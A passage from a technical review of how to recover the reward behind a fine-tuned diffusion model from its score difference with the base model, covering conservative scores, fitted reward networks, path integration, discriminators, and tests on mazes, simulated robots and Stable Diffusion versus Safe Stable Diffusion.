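Khelifa and colleagues illustrated this with two artificial errors of equal average size on a distribution with several clusters. The divergence-free error left the generated distribution unchanged, while the gradient error made the model miss some clusters.

They then followed a network during training on CIFAR-10. The gradient part of its error fell by about two orders of magnitude. The remainder rose early, levelled off and eventually accounted for nearly all of the error. They estimated the gradient part with a second network that can miss some of it, so the remainder's true share may be somewhat lower. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the estimated gradient part still tracked image quality better than the total error did. For their smallest network, the gradient part's rank correlation with image quality was 0.97, against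 0.76 for the total error.

This is compatible with the tiny shares that Tan and colleagues found. They measured the antisymmetric part relative to the whole score, whereas Khelifa and colleagues measured the non-gradient part relative to the error alone. A network can be very nearly a gradient even if most of its error is not.

Vuong and colleagues also argued that their networks' errors were harmless, but their evidence is weaker. They computed the divergence of p·e, divided by p, and found it close to zero on average over noised samples, though not at individual samples. That average equals the integral of the divergence of p·e over all space, which is zero for any error that dies away at large distances, harmful or not.

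In practice, the harmless part may still make sampling less efficient. Khelifa and colleagues' theorem concerns continuous time, but real samplers take a limited number of steps. In an artificial example, Chao and colleagues found that a non-conservative score needed more steps than a conservative one with equal error, because part of each step moved the sample sideways.

Non-conservative scores are a bigger problem for reward recovery than for sampling. A sampler uses the score one step at a time, so it can work even if integrating the score along two paths to the same image gives different values, but a reward must assign the image a single number. Tan and colleagues point out that path-independent integration cannot recover a log-density from a non-conservative score. Likewise, it cannot recover a reward from a non-conservative score difference. Good samples from both models therefore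 do not guarantee that the difference between their scores is close to a gradient.

### When two networks are subtracted

All of these measurements concern single networks. How the difference between two networks behaves has to be inferred, and it depends on how much of their error they share.

Subtracting the scores can make the problem worse because it removes much of the symmetric part of the Jacobian. Written in terms of the model's guess of the clean image, the score contains −x_t/(1−a), so its Jacobian contains −I/(1−a), where I is the identity matrix. At a = 0.99 this adds −100 to every diagonal entry. Where noise pushes an image away from anything realistic, the model's guess hardly changes, so this term dominates. The term is symmetric, which helps keep the antisymmetric share low in a single network, but it is the same in both networks and cancels when their scores are subtracted.

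As an illustration, suppose each network has an antisymmetric share of 0.0019, as on CIFAR-10, and the true score difference has a Jacobian one tenth the size of either network's. If the two antisymmetric parts are unrelated, their squared sizes add up to 0.0038 of one network's squared Jacobian size, compared with 0.01 for the true difference. The antisymmetric share of the measured difference is then about 28%, so two nearly conservative networks can have a difference that is far from conservative. If instead fine-tuning changed the antisymmetric part by only a tenth of its size, the share would be about 0.2%.

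Two models trained separately on different data each make their own errors, so their score difference is further from being the gradient of a reward. A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of the base model and probably keeps many of its errors, which cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

In theory, fine-tuning would also change the base model's output by an exact gradient if it reached the optimum of this objective with the correct weights, even if the base model's own output were not conservative. Khelifa and colleagues prove that, among all fields with the same effect on the density, the gradient has the smallest average square. The path penalty is also an average square, so adding a divergence-free field would raise the penalty without raising the reward.

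If developers omit the penalty, reweight it or stop training early, the change in the score may not be a gradient. When the reward is weak or beta is large, the true difference is small, so even a slight mismatch between the networks' errors can be large relative to it.

An auditor could check directly whether the score difference is a gradient. Tan and colleagues estimated the Jacobian's antisymmetric share by multiplying the Jacobian and its transpose by random vectors, which avoids computing the full matrix. The same calculation works on the score difference, because its Jacobian is the difference between the two models' Jacobians.

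### Obtaining a gradient

One remedy is to make the score a gradient by construction. The network defines a scalar energy E(x, t), and the model uses −∇E as its score, so its density is proportional to exp(−E). If both models have this form, their score difference is the gradient of E_base − E_tuned, and at zero noise the recovered reward is beta·(E_base − E_tuned) plus a constant. Computing it requires no path integral, so the result cannot depend on the choice of path.

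In *Generative diffusion models for lattice field theory*, Aarts, Habibi and colleagues (2026) describe a simple energy model, where the energy is half the squared length of a network's output vector. They applied it to a two-dimensional distribution from a physics problem, for which an ordinary score network had a small rotation. The energy model gave them the density directly, up to normalization, and they could use it in a standard Monte Carlo simulation.

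Training is harder this way because the program has to differentiate the energy with respect to the input to get the score, then differentiate the result with respect to the weights. Thornton and colleagues found this unstable. They blame the high variance of the usual denoising loss and the differentiated network's lack of the normalization and shortcut connections that stabilize ordinary networks. Image quality also drops, by an amount that depends on the construction.

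As a compromise, Chao and colleagues keep the network's ordinary architecture and add a penalty on ‖J − Jᵀ‖² to the training loss. On CIFAR-10, this cut the antisymmetric share from 0.0019 to 0.0008. With a sampler that uses adaptive step sizes, the number of network evaluations fell from 170 to 124 and image quality improved slightly. The remaining antisymmetric part was still about 3% as large as the Jacobian, which could be too much when one network's output is subtracted from another's.

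Both approaches require control over training, which someone auditing finished models does not have, but projection can be applied after training. Thornton and colleagues took a trained score network and fitted an energy whose negative gradient matched the network's output as closely as possible, averaged over noised data. They initialized the energy network with the trained network's weights. The trained network's output is a steadier target than the random noise used in ordinary training.

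The table compares the image quality of these approaches on CIFAR-10 using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The two studies used different networks and samplers, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study and remedy | Ordinary network | With the remedy | Energy model trained directly |
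|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton and colleagues: projection afterwards | 2.21 | 3.01 | 6.17 |
| Chao and colleagues: asymmetry penalty, 1,000 evaluations | 2.50 | 2.48 | 10.97 |

In theory, projection should not change the distribution that a model generates, so the rise from 2.21 to 3.01 probably reflects an imperfect fit. If we project each model separately and subtract the energies, the two fitting errors could obscure a small reward. Fitting one scalar function to the score difference, as Nuti and colleagues do, avoids this problem. With exact fits and the same data, both methods would give the same reward because projection is linear.

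Projection always returns a reward, even if the score difference is mostly rotation. The training loss can help detect this. Averaged over the same data, it is the squared distance from ∇ρ to the gradient closest to the score difference, plus the squared size of the part of the score difference that is not a gradient. No reward network can reduce that second term. The final loss divided by the average squared score difference is therefore an upper limit on the share that no reward can explain. A low value means that the score difference is close to a gradient on those data. A high value could mean that it is not, or that the reward network is too small or needs more training.

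## Fitting a reward network to the score difference

To turn the score difference into a reward, Nuti and colleagues train a third, much smaller network. It takes a noisy data point x and a noise level t and outputs one number, ρ(x, t). Training adjusts this network until the gradient of ρ with respect to x matches the score difference. Both diffusion models stay frozen.

### The training loop

The first version of the algorithm needs a dataset, such as the data on which the developers trained the diffusion models. Each training step works as follows:

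1. Draw a batch of clean samples x_0 from the dataset.
2. Draw a noise level t for each sample, uniformly between 0 and T.
3. Add the corresponding amount of noise to get x_t.
4. Run both diffusion models on x_t and subtract the base model's score from the tuned model's.
5. Compute the gradient of ρ at x_t.
6. Adjust the reward network's weights θ to bring this gradient closer to the score difference.

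The loss is the average squared distance between the two vectors:

L(θ) = E[‖∇ρ_θ(x_t, t) − (tuned score − base score)‖²]

Most losses depend on a network's output, but this one depends on how the output changes with the input. To reduce it, the program has to know how that rate of change responds to each weight. This is a mixed second derivative, taken once with respect to x and once with respect to θ. If d is the score difference, the gradient of the loss for one sample is

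2·(∂∇ρ/∂θ)ᵀ(∇ρ − d)

With n data coordinates and m weights, the mixed derivative has m × n entries, but the program only needs its product with the mismatch ∇ρ − d. It backpropagates once to get ∇ρ, records that calculation, and backpropagates through the record. *Annealed Langevin Posterior Sampling (ALPS)* (2026), which fits scalar networks to diffusion models for image restoration, notes that the extra differentiation makes training more computationally demanding.

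In the earlier example with a quadratic reward, the clean score difference was 2 − x. If the reward network is ρ(x) = θ0 + θ1·x + θ2·x²/2, its gradient is θ1 + θ2·x, so the fit is an ordinary linear regression of the score difference on x. It returns θ1 = 2 and θ2 = −1, and this ρ peaks at x = 2, as the reward does. The constant θ0 drops out of the gradient, so it keeps its initial value, and values of ρ are comparable only at the same noise level.

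### Generating the training data

The second version of the algorithm needs only the two diffusion models. It starts from pure noise and, at each noise level, takes one denoising step with each model from the same point. It stores that point, the noise level and the two resulting points. Half the runs then continue from the base model's result and half from the tuned model's. The algorithm trains the reward network on the stored entries so that ∇ρ matches the tuned model's resulting point minus the base model's.

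The data therefore cover points that either model reaches during sampling. If the sampler adds random noise at each step, both models should use the same noise so that it cancels in the subtraction. With independent noise, the target would still be right on average, but the fit would need more data. Nuti and colleagues' pseudocode does not specify whether the noise is shared.

They used this version to compare the image generator Stable Diffusion with Safe Stable Diffusion. The two have identical weights, but the safe version's sampler also steers away from undesirable prompts, so they differ only in their denoising steps. They generated one image per model for each of 4,703 prompts, with 50 steps per image, which produced about 470,000 entries. They set some of these aside for evaluation. Training took 6,000 steps with batches of 64, or 384,000 entries, which is less than one pass through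 everything they generated. Storing the denoising steps in advance also avoids running the 859-million-parameter diffusion model during reward training.

### Matching means instead of scores

Nuti and colleagues report slightly better results when the target is the difference between the two models' predicted means instead of their scores. The predicted mean is the centre of the distribution from which the sampler draws the next, less noisy point. If b is the variance of the noise that one noising step adds, then

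predicted mean = (x_t + b·score) / sqrt(1−b)

Subtracting the base model's mean from the tuned model's cancels the x_t term and leaves b/sqrt(1−b) times the score difference. This factor is positive, so the means should be subtracted in the same order as the scores.

The paper's appendix has the opposite order, base minus tuned, and explains that the sign flips. The flip occurs because the appendix mistakenly uses the symbol for the score where the formula needs the predicted noise, which points in the opposite direction. The pseudocode of the second algorithm and the slides by Nuti and colleagues both have the tuned model minus the base model. Implementing the appendix formula as written would give a reward that ranks the best samples last.

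The two targets differ by a scale factor that depends on the noise level. Nuti and colleagues treat this factor as one that the guidance scale can absorb. For their simulated walking robots, they used 20 noise levels and a cosine schedule, a common rule for how fast a falls. Under this schedule, the factor is about 0.008 at the lowest noise level and 0.15 in the middle.

Fitting means may work better than fitting scores because it weights the diffusion models' errors much more evenly across noise levels. Converting predicted noise to a score multiplies these errors by about 11 at the lowest noise level and 1.4 in the middle, so errors near the clean end can dominate a loss on scores. For means, the multipliers are about 0.09 and 0.21. The disadvantage is that ρ becomes small near the clean end, where it has to be read as a reward. Rankings at a single noise level are unaffected, but recovering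 r/beta requires dividing ρ by the factor for that level.

### A reward written as a cost

The sign of the reward in the paper's theory also needs attention. Nuti and colleagues give each step of a trajectory an optimality variable, which is 1 if the step was optimal and 0 otherwise. They set the probability of a 1 to exp(−r), where r is the reward for that state and action. A trajectory with a total r of 1 is then optimal with probability 0.37, and one with a total of 2 with probability 0.14. A higher r makes a trajectory less likely to be optimal, so r is really a cost.

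With the usual sign, the probability is

P(optimal | trajectory) = exp(r_1 + r_2 + … + r_N)

where r_i is the reward at step i. Every r_i must be zero or negative for this to be a probability. For any bounded reward, subtracting its maximum achieves that, and for trajectories of fixed length it changes the total only by a constant. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of optimal trajectories is then the base distribution times the exponential of the total reward, normalized. This is the reward-tilted distribution with beta = 1, and ρ estimates the total reward. The algorithms need no change, because they never use r.

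### Rewards for single steps

A planning model's score covers a whole trajectory, but people often want to know the reward for one action. Nuti and colleagues therefore suggest writing ρ as an average over the N steps of the plan:

ρ(plan, t) = (1/N)·[g(s_1, a_1, t) + … + g(s_N, a_N, t)]

Here s_i and a_i are the state and action at step i, and the same small network g scores every step. After training, g(s, a, 0) is the reward for a single state and action. Because of the division by N, g is N times that step's contribution to ρ.

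This form assumes the total reward is a sum over steps. For example, it can't represent a reward for choosing an action similar to the previous one unless the state includes the previous action. Even if the reward is a sum, the soft value at higher noise levels generally isn't, because the early part of a noisy plan carries information about how the later part will turn out. The form is therefore most accurate near zero noise.

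In their maze experiments, Nuti and colleagues cut each 256-step plan into windows of equal length, scored each window and averaged the scores, so that the result would not depend on the number of windows. The windows had 64 steps in a maze without inner walls and 4 steps in the other mazes. No experiment used a window shorter than 4 steps, so the single-step version remains a proposal.

### Network design and cost

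The reward network needs smooth activation functions. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the network's output is piecewise linear in x, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders. The network's bias terms determine where the borders lie but don't affect the gradient within a piece, so this loss provides no gradient for training them. Nuti and colleagues say that the smooth functions Mish and GELU meet the conditions of their uniqueness theorem, and Aarts and colleagues require SiLU or Mish for their energy models.

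The reward networks were small. The maze experiments used fully connected networks, and the others used the encoder of a U-Net, the part of this common image architecture that repeatedly shrinks its input.

| | Mazes | Simulated robots | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer sizes or channels | 32 in the open maze; 128, 64, 32 elsewhere | 64, 64, 128, 128 | 32, 64, 128, 256 |
| Noise levels | 100 | 20 | 50 |
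| Batch size | 256 | 128 | 64 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 50,000 | 6,000 |
| Time on one GPU | about 2 hours (P40) | about 4.5 hours (P40) | about 50 minutes (M40) |

For comparison, training one of the planning diffusion models took about 24 hours on a P40. Someone who already has both diffusion models can therefore fit a reward with little additional compute, at least at this scale.

For mazes and robots, Nuti and colleagues also rescaled every coordinate of the states and actions to a common range. The gradient of ρ is therefore the change in reward per unit of a rescaled coordinate, so anyone comparing the effect of position with that of speed has to undo the scaling first.

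### Integrating along a path

If the score difference is a gradient, integrating it along a path gives the difference in reward between the endpoints, so a reward network is not strictly necessary. *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (2012) used this idea to estimate differences in log-density from a denoising network, averaging the learned gradient over evenly spaced points on a straight line.

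Sjöberg, Lindqvist and colleagues (2023), in *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition*, did the same with diffusion models, because their sampler uses these differences to accept or reject proposed samples. On a two-dimensional Gaussian, where the exact answer is known, using five points on a straight line gave a median relative error of 7.1%, compared with 8.4% for networks trained to output the energy directly. On handwritten digits, where there is no exact answer, the two approaches differed by about 3%.

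This is encouraging, but those experiments integrated one model's score. A difference of scores may be much further from a gradient, and then the answer depends on the path. Take the earlier two-dimensional example, in which the true score difference is (1.5, 0) and the tuned network adds an error of 0.1·(−y, x − 1.5). The true difference in reward/beta between (0, 0) and (1.5, 1) is 2.25. The path integral gives:

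| Path from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1) | Result |
|---|---|
| Right, then up | 2.25 |
| Straight line | 2.10 |
| Up, then right | 1.95 |

The integration doesn't show which answer is right. A fitted network would at least give one consistent answer, which in this example would be 2.25 if the fit averaged over the tuned model's samples.

The path also has to stay where both networks are accurate. A straight line between two photographs passes through superimposed images, which neither network was trained on at low noise. Adding noise makes the intermediate points more like the training inputs, but the integral then gives a difference in soft value rather than reward. Sjöberg and colleagues also tried curved paths that followed their sampler's trajectory, which let them reuse scores already computed.

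Path integration needs no training, but it requires both models' weights and several evaluations of each model per comparison, so scoring many samples takes a lot of compute. It could still be a useful check on a fitted network. An auditor could pick a few pairs of samples, integrate along several paths between each pair, and see whether the reward difference predicted by the network falls within the range of values from those paths.

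### Training a classifier

A classifier can recover a reward from samples alone. Suppose we train it on equal numbers of samples from the base and tuned models. The ideal classifier gives a sample x the probability

D(x) = p_tuned(x) / (p_tuned(x) + p_base(x))

of coming from the tuned model. Its log-odds, log[D/(1−D)], are then the log-ratio of the two densities, which equals r(x)/beta − log Z if tuning reached the tilted distribution. *Refining Generative Process with Discriminator Guidance in Score-based Diffusion Models* (2022) trains such a classifier, called a discriminator, at every noise level to tell real images from generated ones. It then adds the gradient of the log-odds to the model's score as a correction. Nuti and colleagues trained a discriminator on base and expert trajectories as a baseline for their own method.

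This approach works even if the tuned model is only available through a service that returns samples. It can also compare rewards between separate clusters on clean data, where the score difference fails. In the earlier example, the reward was 0 in one cluster and 1 in the other, and tuning raised the second cluster's share from 50% to 73%. An ideal classifier's log-odds would be log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62 in the first cluster and log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 in the second, which differ by 1, as the rewards do.

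However, a classifier can be very accurate without learning the density ratio. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that the estimates usually break down once the KL divergence between the distributions exceeds about 20 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). In one of their tests, a classifier with a single parameter and 10,000 samples still gave an estimate that was far off, and reducing the error linearly took exponentially more data.

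The 20-nat limit is easy to reach in many dimensions. If tuning shifts a standard Gaussian by 1.5 in every coordinate, as in the linear example, each coordinate adds 1.125 nats, so 18 coordinates are enough. The best possible classifier would then be right about 99.9% of the time, leaving almost no difficult cases from which to learn the size of the ratio. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) shows that with too few samples from two distant Gaussians, the log-odds can be very inaccurate even when the classifier has exactly the right form.

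Rhodes and colleagues address this by building a chain of intermediate distributions, training a classifier for each neighbouring pair, and adding up the log-ratios. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) uses a continuous path between the distributions and reports better accuracy than an earlier method of this kind, with training steps that take about a third as long.

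When the distributions overlap heavily, as they should after light fine-tuning, the gradient of the classifier's log-odds becomes unreliable. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, depends on the log-odds but not on their gradient. An error of 0.01·sin(1000x) in the log-odds would barely change the loss, but the gradient would be off by as much as 10. In *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) prove that a discriminator with very low cross-entropy can still guide a model arbitrarily far from its target. They also show that overfitting produces such oscillations, because the discriminator has to separate training samples that lie close together.

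Their remedy is to train the discriminator's gradient directly, which leads back to a loss much like Nuti and colleagues'. The main difference is that it replaces one of the two models' scores with a quantity computed from samples. For reward recovery, the target for ∇ρ would be

−ε/sqrt(1−a) − base score

where ε is the noise added to a sample from the tuned model. The first term averages out to the tuned model's score, so the fit has the right target, though a noisier one than a difference between two networks. An auditor could therefore fit a reward using an open base model's weights and samples from a tuned model whose weights are secret.

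## Checks against known goals in mazes, locomotion and image models

Nuti and colleagues tested their method on three kinds of model pair: planners that move a ball through a maze, planners that make simulated robots run, and two versions of an image generator. In the mazes, they knew where the reward should peak. The robot simulators also have a known reward, but there the researchers only checked whether the recovered reward improved the robots' behaviour. The image generators had no true reward to compare against.

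### Finding the goal in a maze

The mazes come from D4RL, a widely used collection of recorded behaviour for reinforcement learning. In each maze, an agent moves a ball to a goal by controlling its acceleration. Nuti and colleagues used open, U-shaped, medium and large layouts. For each layout, they trained a base model on trajectories with random starts and goals, and then eight expert models, each on trajectories to one fixed goal. They fitted a reward network to each of the 32 pairs of base and expert models using five random seeds, which gave 160 rewards.

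We can work out what a perfect fit would return. If both datasets draw their starting points in the same way, the trajectories for a fixed goal g are distributed like the base trajectories that happened to be heading for g. By Bayes' rule, for a trajectory τ,

log p_expert(τ) − log p_base(τ) = log p(g | τ) − log p(g)

The recovered reward should therefore measure how clearly a trajectory is heading for the goal, which is similar but not identical to rewarding the ball for being there. A ball far from the goal could score well if it is rolling down the only corridor that leads there, and a ball that crosses the goal at speed on its way elsewhere could score badly.

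To locate each reward's peak, the researchers scored short pieces of the base trajectories and gave each maze cell the average score of the pieces that passed through it. They then smoothed this map slightly and counted the reward as correct if its highest point was within one cell of the true goal.

| Mazes | Correct peaks | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and U-shaped | 63 of 80 | 78.75% | ±8.96 |
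| Medium and large | 62 of 80 | 77.50% | ±9.15 |
| All four | 125 of 160 | 78.12% | ±6.40 |

The check allows a one-cell margin because the goal in the data is a circle half a cell wide. The standard U-shaped maze has only seven open cells, so a cell picked at random would pass roughly 40% of the time. A random cell would rarely pass in the large maze, which has more than 40 open cells. The result for the larger mazes is therefore more impressive, even though the percentage is slightly lower.

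The intervals treat all 160 results as independent. The five seeds for each goal share the same maze and target, so a goal that is hard with one seed is probably hard with the others. If the seeds always agreed, there would be only 32 independent results and the overall interval would be about ±14 points.

A simple baseline would also help. All of an expert's trajectories lead to the same place, so looking at where they end would probably identify the goal almost every time. The maze test is best seen as a check that the method works at all. It shows that when a network's gradients are fitted to score differences, the resulting function usually peaks in the right place, but in about a fifth of cases it doesn't.

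In a smaller experiment, Nuti and colleagues reduced the datasets from 10 million transitions (single time steps) to 10,000, or tens of trajectories. The peak was correct in 75.0% of 24 runs. This suggests that the method doesn't need huge datasets. But with only 24 runs, the uncertainty is about ±17 points, so accuracy could have fallen by much more than the three points observed.

### Telling expert trajectories from base ones

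As a second check, the researchers trained a logistic regression classifier for each expert model to predict, from a trajectory's recovered reward alone, whether the trajectory came from the base data or the expert data. The two classes were equally common, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. Averaged over seeds, accuracy ranged from 65.33% to 97.26% across the expert models, with a mean of 83.76% and a median of 84.49%.

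Even a perfect reward would not reach 100% accuracy, because some base trajectories head for the same goal by chance. An accuracy of 65% could mean that the reward is poor or that the goal is in a part of the maze that many base trajectories visit. The paper doesn't give the best achievable accuracy for each goal, which would distinguish these two cases.

The classifier's accuracy alone doesn't show that expert trajectories got higher rewards. If they got lower rewards instead, logistic regression would learn a negative coefficient and be just as accurate. The heat maps show that the sign is right, since a reward with the wrong sign would not usually peak at the goal.

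An earlier student project report, written by Nuti alone, illustrates how the reward changes during denoising. When generation starts, the reward network gives similar values to samples from both models. The values move apart as the noise falls and it becomes clear where each trajectory is going. The theory predicts this because the soft value function is the same everywhere at pure noise.

### Training new agents on the recovered reward

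In the most demanding maze test, Nuti and colleagues trained agents from scratch with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, once using the true reward and once using the recovered one. They then measured how much true reward each agent earned, where an agent that acts at random earns almost none.

| Maze | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the recovered reward | Ratio |
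|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 92.89 ± 11.79 | 76.45 ± 19.10 | 82% |
| U-shaped | 94.94 ± 8.89 | 74.52 ± 18.32 | 78% |
| Medium | 423.21 ± 51.30 | 276.10 ± 65.21 | 65% |
| Large | 388.76 ± 121.39 | 267.56 ± 98.45 | 69% |

The average of the four ratios is 73.72%. This is stronger evidence than the position of the peak, because the PPO agent tries behaviour that appears in neither dataset. If the recovered reward were too high in some corner of the maze, the agent could learn to go there instead of to the goal.

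The loss here was about a third in the larger mazes, compared with a fifth in the two simple ones, yet the peak was in the right place almost equally often in both groups. A correct peak is evidently not enough when the ball has to travel a long way round walls, and errors in the rest of the function probably matter more there. The difference between heading for the goal and staying at it may also have reduced the agents' reward.

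PPO adds a lot of noise. In the large maze, results varied widely even with the true reward, and the ranges for the two rewards overlap in every maze except the medium one. The ratios would be easier to interpret if the paper also included agents trained on a crude substitute, such as the distance to the recovered peak.

### Steering simulated robots

HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d are simulated two-dimensional robots that should move forward as fast as possible. For each robot, Nuti and colleagues trained a base model on recordings with low rewards and an expert model on recordings with high rewards. They fitted a reward network to the score difference and used its gradient to guide the base model. For comparison, they also guided the base model with a discriminator with the same architecture as the reward network, trained to tell base trajectories from expert ones.

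Each result in the main experiments comes from 512 runs for each of five seeds. The researchers also used the same recovered rewards to steer models that had not been used to fit them. One group ("medium" in the table) performed better than the original base models, and the other consisted of weak base models retrained with new seeds.

| Model being steered | Robot | Unsteered | Discriminator | Recovered reward |
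|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original base | HalfCheetah | 30.38 | 30.41 | 31.65 |
| | Hopper | 24.67 | 25.12 | 27.04 |
| | Walker2d | 28.20 | 27.98 | 38.40 |
| | **Mean** | **27.75** | **27.84** | **32.36** |
| Unseen medium base | HalfCheetah | 59.41 | 70.79 | 69.32 |
| | Hopper | 58.80 | 59.42 | 64.97 |
| | Walker2d | 96.12 | 96.75 | 102.05 |
| | **Mean** | **71.44** | **75.65** | **78.78** |
| New seeds | HalfCheetah | 31.74 | not tested | 33.06 |
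| | Hopper | 22.95 | not tested | 25.03 |
| | Walker2d | 30.44 | not tested | 42.40 |
| | **Mean** | **28.38** | | **33.50** |

The recovered reward improved the score in all nine cases. With the original base models, Walker2d improved by 36% and accounted for almost three quarters of the average gain, while HalfCheetah improved by only 4%. The discriminator barely helped these models. On the medium HalfCheetah model, it beat the recovered reward by 1.47 points, but the reported uncertainty of its score was 1.92.

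The similar gains on unseen models with new seeds are the most informative result of this experiment, because they suggest that the reward network learned something general about how skilled movement differs from clumsy movement. If it had only fit the quirks of one base model, its gradient would be of little use for steering another.

The results depend on the guidance scale and the denoising step at which guidance stops. Nuti and colleagues used different values for each robot and each method. They described the results as stable when they varied these settings for the recovered reward, but Hopper's average over the variations was 22.32 and its worst result was 19.65. Both are below the unsteered scores of the two weak Hopper models in the table, so a badly chosen setting could make the robot worse. Nuti and colleagues don't explain how they picked the final values. If they used the true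 score, the test relied partly on the reward that the method was meant to recover.

The settings are also a clue to why the discriminator did poorly. Its guidance stopped with 8 of the 20 denoising steps left for HalfCheetah and 10 for Hopper, whereas guidance with the recovered reward skipped only the last one or two. The discriminator's gradient may have been unreliable at low noise, a weakness that Verine and colleagues later analysed.

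### Why better steering is indirect evidence

A gradient can improve a robot's score just by pushing the robot's plans in a helpful direction on average. A function that rewarded Walker2d for staying upright would probably raise its score, because a robot that falls over can't keep running, but the true reward is mainly about speed. A function that rewarded some other habit shared by the skilled recordings would also differ from the true reward, whether or not that habit helped the robot run.

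Steering also tests the reward network mostly at noise levels where nobody would use its output as a reward. During most of the denoising process, the network is meant to supply the gradient of the soft value function, and guidance stopped before the end. The network could therefore steer well and still give inaccurate rewards for clean trajectories.

The guided base model would reproduce the expert model if the scores and relative reward were exact and the guidance scale were right. Nuti and colleagues don't list the expert models' performance scores, so the paper doesn't show how much of the gap between the base and expert models the guidance closed. If the reported results use D4RL's usual scale, on which a random policy gets 0 and an expert policy 100, the improvement from 27.75 to 32.36 closed about 6% of the gap to an expert policy. The limiting factor might be the reward network, the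 guidance procedure or the weak base model, but this experiment doesn't show which.

The simulators calculate the true reward of any trajectory, so one could score the same held-out trajectories with both the true and learned rewards and check whether they agree. The paper reports no such correlation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Generative Planning Models in Trajectory Space* (2024), a master's thesis on a related method that needs only one diffusion model, does compare total rewards per trajectory in this way. On HalfCheetah, its learned reward failed to steer the model properly towards expert behaviour, yet it was closer to the true reward than the reward from AIRL, an established adversarial method. How well a reward steers is therefore not always a guide to its accuracy, although the comparison with AIRL does not establish that the learned reward was close to the true one. *Recovering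 Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) also does without a second diffusion model and learns the reward from expert demonstrations.

### Stable Diffusion and its safer sampler

For images, Nuti and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion with Safe Stable Diffusion, a version meant to produce fewer inappropriate images. They generated samples using prompts from I2P, a set designed to trick Stable Diffusion into making unsafe images. The recovered reward separated held-out samples from the two models with over 90% accuracy.

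The researchers also picked out the images with the highest and lowest rewards in batches of held-out samples. The high-reward images were safe, while the low-reward ones typically contained hateful, offensive or disturbing material. The paper shows three of each, with the unsafe ones blurred. These examples suggest the reward is related to harm, at least at the extremes.

However, nobody labelled the images for harm, so the experiment gives no error rate for detecting it. The 90% figure is about which model produced an image. In the earlier project report, Nuti labelled the two groups "Base (unsafe)" and "Expert (safe)", but ordinary Stable Diffusion can produce a harmless image even when the prompt was chosen to provoke a harmful one, and the safe version can still produce harmful images.

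A short calculation shows how different the two tasks are. Suppose that the reward depended only on whether an image is harmful. On an equal mix of images from the two models, the best possible accuracy at naming the source would be

1/2 + (h_base − h_safe)/2

where h_base and h_safe are the shares of harmful images from each model. To get above 90%, these shares would have to differ by more than 80 percentage points. Even if the safe version never produced a harmful image, more than 80% of the ordinary version's images would have to be harmful. The paper doesn't report either share. If the real gap was smaller, the network must also have picked up on something else, such as degrees of harm or changes in style and composition.

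Using this pair to test reward recovery has a more basic problem. The two versions share the same weights, and only the safe one's sampler steers away from undesirable prompts. In its simplest form, this steering subtracts a multiple of the change that those prompts make to the score. As in classifier-free guidance, that change is the gradient of the log-probability that the image fits the prompts. A perfectly fitted reward would therefore measure how poorly an image matches the undesirable prompts, according to Stable Diffusion's own scores.

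This is a reasonable thing to recover, and the experiment shows that the method runs on a large image generator. But no developer tuned the safe version towards a reward, so there was no trained objective to find. A network that can tell two generators apart may not have detected the difference their developers intended.

### Models tuned towards a known scorer

In the maze and locomotion experiments, both the base and the expert model learned from recorded trajectories, so these experiments did not involve reward tuning either. Training had no KL penalty, beta or reward-tilted target distribution.

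It is unclear whether the reward would be easier or harder to recover with a fine-tuned model. A fine-tuned network probably shares more of its errors with the base model, which would help. But light fine-tuning may leave a much smaller difference to learn from than the large one between trajectories towards one goal and trajectories towards random goals.

The obvious test is to tune an image model on a known scorer, recover a reward from the base and tuned weights, and compare it with that scorer. No published study appears to have done this. The closest is *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026), which tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on 13 scorers. Ten measure image statistics, such as compressibility and sharpness. The other three are learned models: an aesthetic score, PickScore and CLIP score.

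Hamidieh and colleagues left out one tuned model at a time and approximated its noise predictions with a weighted sum of the other twelve models' predictions. Images generated from this combination achieved an average of 67% of the left-out model's reward gain, with 76% for compressibility, 33% for PickScore and 25% for the aesthetic score. The evidence is thin, since they used three animal prompts with one seed each. They also fitted the weights to the left-out model, so the experiment shows how much the tuned models have in common but doesn't produce a reward to compare with the scorer.

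Their experiments on language models suggest a possible limit on recovery. They tuned 20 copies of a language model on different rewards and computed each copy's log-ratio to the original, which is what a recovered reward should represent. The log-ratios varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards. If diffusion models behave similarly, tuning on two different rewards could change a model in nearly the same way, and the recovered reward might fit both about equally well.

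The scorers needed for a proper test already exist. *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance* (2025) defines compressibility as the negative file size of an image. Its aesthetic scorer is a small network that takes features from the image encoder CLIP as input and was trained on human ratings from 1 to 10. Either can score thousands of images with little compute.

Suitable tuned models are harder to find. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes DDPO, the method that Hamidieh and colleagues used, and applies it to both scorers. But DDPO maximizes the reward without a KL penalty, as *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning* (2024) notes, so a disagreement between the recovered reward and the scorer could come from the tuning instead of the recovery method. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*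 (2023) gives an extreme example, in which a tuned model collapsed onto one kind of high-reward image. A reward recovered from such a model would favour that kind of image over others that the scorer rates just as highly.

Fine-tuning can also replace the intended quality with a side effect. DDPO's compressibility model removed backgrounds and smoothed the rest, and its aesthetic model turned natural-looking pictures into artistic drawings. A reward recovered from the aesthetic model might therefore mostly measure whether an image is a drawing, yet still correlate with the aesthetic score on samples from the base and fine-tuned models. The comparison should also include other images, such as drawings with low aesthetic scores and photographs with high ones.

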